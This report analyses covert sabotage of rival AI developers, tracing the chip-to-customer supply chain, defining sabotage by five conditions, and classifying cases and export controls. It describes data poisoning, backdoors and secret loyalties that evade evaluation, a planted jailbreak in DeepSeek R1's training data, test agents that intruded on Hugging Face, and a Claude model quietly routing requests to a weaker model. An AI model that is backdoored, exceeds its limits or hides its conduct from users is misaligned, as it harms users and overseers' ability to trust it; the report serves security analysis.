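# Covert Sabotage of Rival AI Developers: What Counts and How It Could Be Detected

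## How frontier AI is built and what it depends on

Covert sabotage of a rival AI developer is interference meant to delay or worsen the rival's AI programme, in which the saboteur hides the act, its effect or their own identity. The parties are states and companies that compete over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Few organisations build such models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who has how much computing power, covers five of the leading ones in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All of them rely on outsiders at nearly every step and can check only part of what those outsiders deliver. Following one model from the purchase of chips to the paying customer shows this most easily.

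### Chips

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers, and it takes so much arithmetic that developers use accelerators, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft mainly use Nvidia's accelerators, according to Epoch AI, while Google and Amazon have their own designs, the TPU and Trainium respectively.

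Nvidia designs chips but outsources their manufacture. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists the suppliers that Nvidia names in its annual report: TSMC and Samsung as foundries, the three big memory manufacturers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors. In outline, a foundry, nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, makes the logic die, which does the calculations, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron stacks memory dies into high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the logic die fast enough to keep it running. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a single package, and contractors build the packages into servers.

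Several of these steps have one supplier. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), no current alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging matches its scale or yield, and ASML alone makes the ultraviolet machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 per cent. It adds that most AI chips are made using versions of one manufacturing process, which two or three plants probably support.

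Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the layers on a common scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single seller scores 100² = 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Ultraviolet lithography sits at 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, which is what one firm with 90 per cent of the market produces by itself, and high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174. Cloud computing comes to only 1,410 and the use of frontier models to about 1,150, so the companies that the public worries about are the least concentrated part of the chain. Akimitsu also points out that an input far upstream is usually such a small share of the final cost that a price rise hardly matters. What a buyer has to fear is losing the input altogether. (Competition authorities have little reach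 over these layers, which is one reason governments contest them with export controls.)

A developer can run test calculations on a new accelerator and compare its speed with the data sheet, but it has no practical way to inspect billions of transistors. So it trusts that the circuits match the design, that the firmware (the low-level software built into the device) came from the maker, and that a chip that passed its factory tests still calculates correctly a year later.

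### The data centre

Accelerators need a building, electricity and cooling, which developers often rent. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use; they rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

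OpenAI depends on several companies at Abilene, Texas, the flagship site of its Stargate project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the Nvidia chips and OpenAI as their user. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, built the site, which draws power from on-site natural gas and the grid, according to Epoch AI. Fewer companies are involved at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips, probably its own Trainium2, and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

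These buildings differ from older data centres mainly in their electrical load. Clancy and Naugle (2026) report in *AI Sovereignty* that a rack of AI servers currently needs 30 to 100 kilowatts, with some needing 250, and that liquid cooling becomes necessary above about 100 kilowatts. A large site therefore has its own substation, rows of cooling units and a line of backup generators, usually diesel. Operators can't easily refit an old hall to meet these power and cooling needs.

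Two measures of size are in circulation. IT power is the capacity that the computing hardware needs. Total facility power adds cooling and other overhead, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a particular site. The largest sites by IT power in Epoch AI's data for late 2026 are these, with computing power expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would match it:

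| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Figures like these become outdated within months. Clancy and Naugle took 751 MW for New Carlisle and 295 MW for Abilene from Epoch AI's data, and both numbers still circulate. They appear to be total facility power, because New Carlisle had 626 MW of IT power at the start of 2026 and 626 × 1.2 is 751, while two Abilene buildings at 147 MW each make 294. If so, Clancy and Naugle count overhead twice, since they add 14 per cent for it. On the same basis, New Carlisle is now at roughly 1,240 MW and Abilene, with eight buildings, is at about 1,180 MW, four times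 its level less than a year ago.

Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, so New Carlisle and Abilene could easily rank in the opposite order. Epoch AI also infers from construction times, without direct confirmation, that the newest buildings at both sites are running. In September Oracle said it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings.

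Even with that uncertainty, computing power is concentrated at a few sites. The five sites in the table hold about 28 per cent of the IT power at the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks, and 15 of the 99 are in Texas. The five sites' global share is smaller, because Epoch AI covers perhaps 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power and focuses most on the United States. China's best-documented site is still far smaller than these five. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 170 MW and 81,000 H100 equivalents.

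A developer that rents data center capacity has to take the owner's account of events largely on trust. The owner's staff have physical access to the machines, decide when to repair or replace them, and often supply the readings the developer uses to detect problems. The developer also depends on the grid operator and the gas supplier, with whom it may have no contract.

### Software and data

A developer's own code relies on many layers of other people's software to run on the chips. For Nvidia's hardware, the bottom layer is CUDA, which turns general instructions into operations for the chip. Above it are frameworks such as PyTorch, libraries that pass results between thousands of chips, and many other open-source packages, some maintained by a few volunteers. Engineers read only a fraction of the code they install. Switching to a different chip maker's software is hard. Epoch AI describes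 the software for Chinese accelerators as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, where they can get them, for at least the next few years.

The other ingredient is training data, trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) of it. Much comes from the public web and public code repositories. Developers license some of it, pay contractors to write and grade examples, and generate a growing part with earlier models. Nobody reads it all. Developers filter it by program, and they trust that what gets through is what it looks like, which is also what makes training data a target. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) contrasts AI models with ordinary software, where programmers write explicit instructions that a reviewer can read. A model learns its behaviour from patterns in its training data, so a bad example in that data leaves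 no line of code to find afterwards.

### The training run

A training run is the long computation, on many chips at once, that produces the model. Clancy and Naugle found a median length of 1,572 hours, about 65 days, among 13 notable models of 2025 with a known training time. The longest took 135 days. (Thirteen is a thin sample, since developers publish less than they used to.)

For most of the run the model practises predicting the next token. Its loss measures how badly it does:

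L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over N tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39; at one half it is 0.69. Engineers plot the loss during training and compare the curve with their predictions from smaller runs. The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. If the loss suddenly spikes or plateaus, they look for a fault.

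The loss curve is an average, though, so it can hide a large change on a small share of tokens. If one token in a thousand concerns some specialised skill, and the loss on those tokens rises by 0.5, the overall loss rises by 0.0005, which is too small to see on the plot.

Chips fail during runs of this size, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and of whatever else the run needs to resume. With a checkpoint every hour, a crash loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. Errors that cause no crash lose more. If engineers discover a fault that began three weeks ago, every checkpoint since then contains it, and going back to a clean copy throws away about a third of a 65-day run.

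### Evaluation and sale

After this stage and further training on examples and rewards, the developer tests the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Outsiders write many of these benchmarks. The developer trusts that the answer keys are right, that the scoring program works, and that the questions have not leaked into the training data. Scores are also subject to sampling error. On 500 independent questions with a true success rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point drop between two versions is weak evidence of a real decline.

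Most customers then reach the model through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The weights usually stay on servers that the developer controls. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that inference, the running of finished models, took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. At this stage, it is the customer who has to trust the seller, because the customer, which may itself be an AI company, sees the answers but has to take the seller's word for which model produced them.

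### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The standard terms in information security for what a developer wants to protect along this chain are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping sensitive information secret. Banerjee and Aarne give the theft of model weights as an example of a breach. Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted. A backdoor in a frontier model, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, violates integrity. Availability means that systems work when people need them. A denial-of-service attack that disrupts a data centre violates availability.

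Banerjee and Aarne think that the market already protects availability well, since outages lose companies revenue and customers, but that integrity gets too little attention. Their claim about availability fits the sale of a finished model better than its training, because customers notice within minutes when a chatbot stops answering but don't notice when a training run ends three weeks late.

### Why delay matters

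A three-week delay can matter because competitors keep building larger sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT power has doubled every ten. If the computing-power trend continues and a developer opens a record-size site d months late, the record will have grown by a factor of 2^(d/7) during the delay. That is an increase of about 35 per cent after three months and 81 per cent after six.

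Idle hardware is costly as well. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion, and its cost model attributes about two thirds of such costs to servers and networks. If that equipment has a working life of five years, it loses roughly $15 million in value every day, whether or not it does useful work. Lost computing time also affects later models, because they build on earlier experiments, which Epoch AI estimates took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, more than final training runs.

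Clancy and Naugle compare the AI contest to air power, where a small fleet of the latest generation would fare well against a larger fleet several generations older. On that view, a delay is serious once it leaves a country a generation behind. But they call their measures notional, and nobody yet knows how many months make a generation in AI.

The record so far suggests that a developer can recover from a short delay. Google's site in Papillion led Epoch AI's list for about three weeks in 2024 before Colossus 1 overtook it, and New Carlisle took the lead in June 2025. Developers that lose first place can regain it, at least while each new site is much larger than the last. A delay does lasting damage only if the leader can turn a few months' lead into a lasting advantage, for instance by using its better model to speed up research, or by winning customers and contracts that the delayed developer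 does not win back.

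## What counts as covert sabotage

A model can be three weeks late because chips failed, because a supplier served a bigger customer first, or because a competitor tampered with the training run. The developer may see much the same damage each time, so deciding whether it was sabotage requires knowing what the other party did and why.

An act is covert sabotage if it meets five conditions: it is deliberate, it targets a rival's AI programme, it interferes with something the rival is entitled to rely on, it is meant to delay or worsen the programme, and the saboteur conceals the act, its effect or who committed it. The act doesn't have to succeed, so tampering that an engineer undoes within an hour still counts.

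### The five conditions

Requiring a deliberate act rules out accident and negligence. Accelerators sometimes fail on their own, and a data-centre owner that skimps on maintenance can delay a tenant's work by weeks without intending any harm. Even a fault that looks targeted may be innocent. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude, Anthropic's model, refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial version instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently. An "act" does have to include some omissions, though. If a data-centre owner has promised to report faults, deliberately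 keeping quiet about one has the same effect as tampering.

The target is the rival's whole programme, including its model, chips, power supply, experiments and staff time. The saboteur must also be a competitor, or someone acting for one. This is the most arbitrary of the five conditions, since a disgruntled employee can do identical damage. It is worth keeping because a competitor gains from every week the victim loses, and so has a motive to attack again. Dismissal and prosecution usually stop an employee, but they do little to stop a foreign state.

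Entitlement matters most because it separates sabotage from hard competition. A company may quietly hire away a rival's best engineer, or buy up the chips the rival wanted, specifically to slow the rival down, but it takes nothing the rival had a right to keep. A developer has a clear claim to its own machines and code, and to whatever a supplier has promised by contract. Its claim on free software is weaker because it usually has no contract with the volunteers who maintain a package, but it can expect the package to match its description. Its claim is weakest for text scraped from the public web, because nobody owes a developer good training data. It can object only to material that someone has disguised in order to deceive it.

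(Entitlement does make the definition depend on contracts and laws, which the parties often read differently. Several of the disputed cases below are disputes about exactly this.)

An act counts as covert sabotage only if it is intended to delay or damage the rival's AI programme. Intent is hard to prove because the victim can observe only the effects. Without this condition, however, ordinary supply problems would all be treated as suspected attacks.

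Finally, concealment separates covert sabotage from open denial, such as a published export control, and from overt attack. Some writers use "sabotage" for interference that isn't concealed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which countries slow AI development by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. The interference has to be "substantial" but need not be secret, and the threat may be enough without an attack. That usage suits a theory of deterrence, because a threat can deter only if the other side knows about it. But it would also put a missile strike in the same category as a corrupted software library, even though a missile strike is obvious to its victim.

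### Hiding the act, the effect or the author

A saboteur can hide the act, its effect or who was responsible without hiding the other two. If a fire destroys a developer's substation and investigators find petrol, they know about the act and its effect but not who the saboteur was. If sabotage keeps crashing a training run and engineers blame the hardware, they know about the effect but not the act that caused it.

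An open act can also have a hidden effect. A chip maker might publish a firmware update under its own name and describe it as a security fix, without mentioning that it slows the chip on large training jobs. An AI developer using the chip would know who changed the firmware and when, but would have no reason to measure the chip's speed again.

Sabotage is hardest to deal with when its effects are hidden, because a developer that hasn't noticed a loss has no reason to investigate. For instance, it may mistake a one-point fall in a benchmark score for sampling error. A developer that sees the effect but not the act behind it at least starts looking for a cause, though perhaps in the wrong place. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, worked this way for a time. Engineers saw the machines break but had ordinary explanations to try first.

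Concealment refers to what the saboteur tried to hide at the time, so neither later discovery nor general suspicion changes the classification. A state that everyone suspects is still concealing its role if it refuses to confirm anything.

### Spying, stealing and subverting

A rough way to distinguish sabotage from spying is to ask whether the actor would be content if the victim's programme kept working at full strength. A spy would be, and might even prefer it because there would be more to learn, but a saboteur would have failed.

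The test helps classify an October 2026 case at OpenAI. Federal prosecutors accuse a former engineer of hiding an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, where it stayed for at least several days. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they also allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a Saudi AI initiative, and that officers arrested him three days before a one-way flight to Riyadh. No court has tested these allegations, and contact with a royal does not establish that anyone directed him. Even if prosecutors prove every detail, the charge concerns eavesdropping. They say he had modified the recorder so that it exchanged no data with the television, and nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI's models or training runs got worse. Recorded conversations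 could help a saboteur later, but that risk does not make the recording itself sabotage.

Theft does not count as covert sabotage, for the same reason. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes the indictment of a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, on charges of taking AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies based in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Copying Google's secrets might shrink its lead by helping a competitor catch up, but Google keeps the originals and its own programme does not slow down.

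Subversion is harder to distinguish from sabotage because it can use the same methods. Banerjee and Aarne, who work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, define *model sabotage* as degrading a model's capabilities or performance. The attacker poisons the model to make it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or more expensive to run. In *model subversion*, the attacker plants behaviour that makes the model advance the attacker's interests. The crudest form is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. Backdoors are worse because ordinary evaluations can miss them. The worst case is a secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's goals across many situations without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't scheme for an attacker in this way, but may soon be able to.

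A subverter wants the model to succeed, at least until the subverter needs to use it. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario for 2028, Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs only in American software. The plan depends on millions of engineers liking the product. After nine months the developer discovers the backdoor, companies have to rewrite years of software, and Chinese firms gain market share. If the planners intended that gain, the operation was sabotage as well as subversion, but an investigator would need to know their aims to tell.

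Covert sabotage includes more than what Banerjee and Aarne call model sabotage. They leave out attacks that slow development by adding bugs or inefficiencies to training infrastructure, although they consider such attacks quite plausible in an intense race between the United States and China. They also consider model sabotage relatively easy to detect with benchmarks and performance monitoring. That seems right for a large, general loss of ability, but an average score can hide a small or specialised one.

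They concede that states have had little reason to bother so far, because there was no urgent race and AI was not yet instrumental in developing weapons. AI's military role is already changing. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). This use makes the model a more attractive target, even though it isn't the same as designing weapons with it.

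### "Supply chain risk" in US law

10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from 2010, defines a related idea, "supply chain risk". It means the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, or add harmful functions to it, at any stage from design to maintenance, in order to spy on its use or to block, disrupt or weaken it. Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left the military open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions said the danger came from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

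The statute covers more kinds of conduct than covert sabotage, since it includes surveillance and subversion and does not require secrecy. It covers fewer targets, because it protects certain government systems and not a competitor's AI programme. It also addresses risk, so the Secretary of War may exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts before the supplier has done anything.

In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label to Anthropic. The Pentagon had asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In February Hegseth gave the company three days to give way. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. (Judge Rita Lin, who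 heard the California case, pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security.)

Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a four-page Pentagon memorandum that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, makes a more moderate case. It accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure of what they have.

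Anthropic replied that it has no such control. It gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before approving.

Two courts have now ruled, with different outcomes. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held the designation under § 3252 unlawful. By then the government had backed away from the backdoor theory and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Its remaining reason was distrust, based largely on Anthropic's public criticism, and Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written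 to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In her view, officials who feared a saboteur would not have kept negotiating.

The government had made a parallel designation under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld it by two votes to one. As ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions and held that the government need not show a bad motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates.

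Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

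The majority's standard may well suit procurement, because a buyer can reasonably ask only whether a product might fail it, whatever the reason. But a finding of sabotage is an accusation, so motive and secrecy matter. Anthropic stated its two restrictions in its contracts and defended them in public, and it was the Pentagon's supplier, not its rival. Without the backdoor theory, the remaining danger is that a future version of Claude might contain refusals that Anthropic hid and the Pentagon's tests missed. That would be serious, but the government produced no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to.

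Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, one designation was unlawful and the other stood, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own work and the work its contractors do for it.

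### The worst batch and the silent state

A hypothetical company makes AI accelerators and also trains its own models. In a typical batch, 1 per cent of the chips fail each year, and the sales contract allows up to 2 per cent. The company keeps the good batches and knowingly ships its closest rival 100,000 chips from the worst ones, whose failure rates are just within the limit.

The rival has about 1,000 more failures a year than it would with typical chips, or 2.7 a day. If all the chips work on one training run, and each failure sets the run back an hour through lost work and restarting, the extra failures take up 11 per cent of every day, or more than a week over a 65-day run.

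The act is deliberate and hidden, and its aim is delay, so whether it counts as sabotage depends on what the rival was entitled to receive. If the contract promises only the 2 per cent limit, the rival got what it paid for and should have negotiated better terms. This standard may be too lenient, but sellers are allowed to favour some customers, and people don't call that sabotage when the neglected customer is a carmaker. The act does count as sabotage if the contract promised chips of average quality, or if the seller knew of a defect that the agreed tests would miss and said nothing when the rival asked, because the seller has then deceived the rival about the goods.

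Suppose a state's intelligence service finds a flaw in the software a rival state uses for training. The flaw silently corrupts some results. The service fixes the copies its own country's developers use and tells nobody else, hoping the rival will waste months.

The motive is as hostile as the chip maker's, but this isn't sabotage. The service did not create the flaw or make it worse, and a state has no general right to its adversary's help with debugging. Planting the flaw would have been sabotage. So would intercepting a warning that an independent researcher had sent to the rival, because that interferes with the rival's communications. Silence would also count as sabotage if it came from the rival's own cloud provider and the provider had a contractual duty to report faults.

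### Real cases against the five conditions

Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass its safeguards. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges that a man travelled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of a major AI company, threw a Molotov cocktail at a residence there in April, and tried to set a related business on fire. ByteDance accused an intern of interfering with its training runs, OpenAI traced an intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face to its own test agents, and attackers struck data centres in the Gulf. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its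 AI will now tell users* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first passed some requests about AI development to a weaker model without telling users.

| Case | Deliberate act | Rival's AI programme | Entitled reliance | Aim to delay or worsen | Concealed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst batch (imagined) | Yes | Yes | Depends on contract | Yes | Yes | Sabotage if the seller broke a promise or deceived the buyer |
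| Silent state (imagined) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Hostile silence |
| ByteDance intern | Alleged | No, his own employer's | Yes | Alleged | Alleged | Insider sabotage |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Some users' | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, from the user at the time | Borderline |
| Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No | Open contract dispute |
| OpenAI bugging charge | Alleged | Alleged target; link to a rival unproven | Yes | No | Alleged | Espionage, if proved |
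| Google trade-secret case | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Theft |
| DeepSeek R1 poisoning | Yes | No, an outside researcher | Weak claim | No sign of it | At first | Subversion |
| San Francisco firebombing charge | Alleged | No | Yes | Alleged aim was to kill | No | Overt attack |
| Hugging Face intrusion | No known human intent | No | Yes | No sign of it | Author unknown at first | Test that escaped its limits |
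| Gulf data-centre strikes | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Uncertain | No | Overt attack |

None of the real cases clearly meets all five conditions. The ByteDance case would fail only because the intern worked for the company he allegedly harmed. If a competitor had paid him, it would be a clear example. Claude Fable 5 is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to build competing AI systems with its model, but a customer whose request went to a weaker model got no notice at the time.

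## How export controls differ from covert interference

A chip export control meets three of the five conditions for covert sabotage. It is deliberate, it targets a rival's AI programme, and the government imposing it may want to delay that programme. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS issues concurrent rules*, a law firm's analysis, describes the US rules of December 2024 as "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI". Because export controls and sabotage can share a hostile aim, the difference has to lie in whether the government hides what it is doing and whether it interferes with anything the rival is entitled to rely on.

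### How a chip control works

The United States controls exports of AI chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to list sensitive goods and to require a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country.

BIS defines the chips by performance. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

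TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 has the same processing speed and more memory. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, reaches about 36,000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets two limits for chips exported to China, one on total processing performance (21,000) and one on memory bandwidth. If a chip exceeds either limit, the Bureau presumes that it will refuse a licence. It reviews other applications case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that the sale won't delay any American order, that shipments to China won't exceed half of the product's US shipments, and that the buyer will screen its own remote users. An independent American laboratory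 must also test a sample from each shipment.

Exporting without a required licence can lead to 20 years in prison. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The legal means of challenging export controls are weak. Under *Part 756* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, a person directly harmed by an administrative decision, such as a refused licence, can appeal it to BIS itself but cannot appeal the rule behind it. The 2018 act exempts most export-control work from ordinary administrative procedure (GovInfo), including the standard provisions on judicial review (PolicyRisk, *§4821 Administrative Procedure*). Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that BIS exceeded its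 powers. However, the challenger may never see the evidence, because BIS's *§ 756.3 Judicial review of agency action* allows the government to show classified grounds to the judge alone.

### Where the controls stand

In early December 2026, the H200 is still eligible for a licence, but Nvidia has stopped selling it to China, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

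The newest US rule concerns rented chips. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced accelerators could often use them over the internet, for instance in a Malaysian data centre. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That is equivalent to about 750 H100s, as estimated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 0.05 per cent of the capacity at Colossus 2.

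The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide data-centre applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

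Three further measures are close to becoming law. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to put them in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools, including those that allied countries sell, and the Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. By November the administration had worked with lawmakers on the bills but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

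China's controls apply further up the supply chain, to the materials that chipmakers need. In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), but exporters still need licences and may not supply US military users. China has also paused its October 2025 expansion of controls on rare earths, a group of metals with many electronic and military uses. The pause lasts until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

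China has a lot of leverage over mineral exports. In 2025 it produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Four tests

An investigator can distinguish open restrictions from sabotage by asking whether the government announced the measure, whether a public law authorises it, whether those it harms can contest it, and whether the goods that still arrive work as advertised.

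Export controls are announced, so the developers they target can adapt. A Chinese developer that knows it can't buy Blackwell chips can buy from Huawei, redesign its model to need less computing, or lobby for a licence. A developer whose chips have been secretly slowed doesn't know it needs to adapt.

Legal authorisation distinguishes export controls from covert sabotage only if it is public. US law allows the president to approve covert action in secret, so an operation can be legal under US law and still be covert sabotage. The legal basis for a public rule can also be doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS also supported a bill that would have extended its powers to remote access. Congress never passed the bill, but BIS issued the November rule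 anyway. If a court decides that BIS lacked the power to issue it, the rule will have been unlawful but not covert.

Formal appeals do little for a rival state, but it can at least bargain over an export control it knows about, whereas a government cannot offer to end covert interference that it denies. China, for example, suspended its mineral ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late 2025, and it has since timed each extension of the suspension to match their trade truce.

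The last test covers what a government does to goods it has allowed through. The laboratory check in the January rule is meant to catch chips that are faster than the licence allows, but because it measures processing speed and memory bandwidth, it would also reveal a chip that is slower than its data sheet states. The check is a limited safeguard, because the laboratory tests a sample and must have its headquarters in the United States, and a short test would miss a fault that appears only after months of use.

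The first and last tests matter most, because a hidden measure, or goods that secretly underperform, may be sabotage. A control that fails only the other two tests may be illegal or unfair, but the victim knows about it.

### Containment and national security

China objects to the controls as illegitimate, even though Washington publishes them openly. On 17 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the remote-access rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it suppresses China's high-tech industries (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between China and third countries, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

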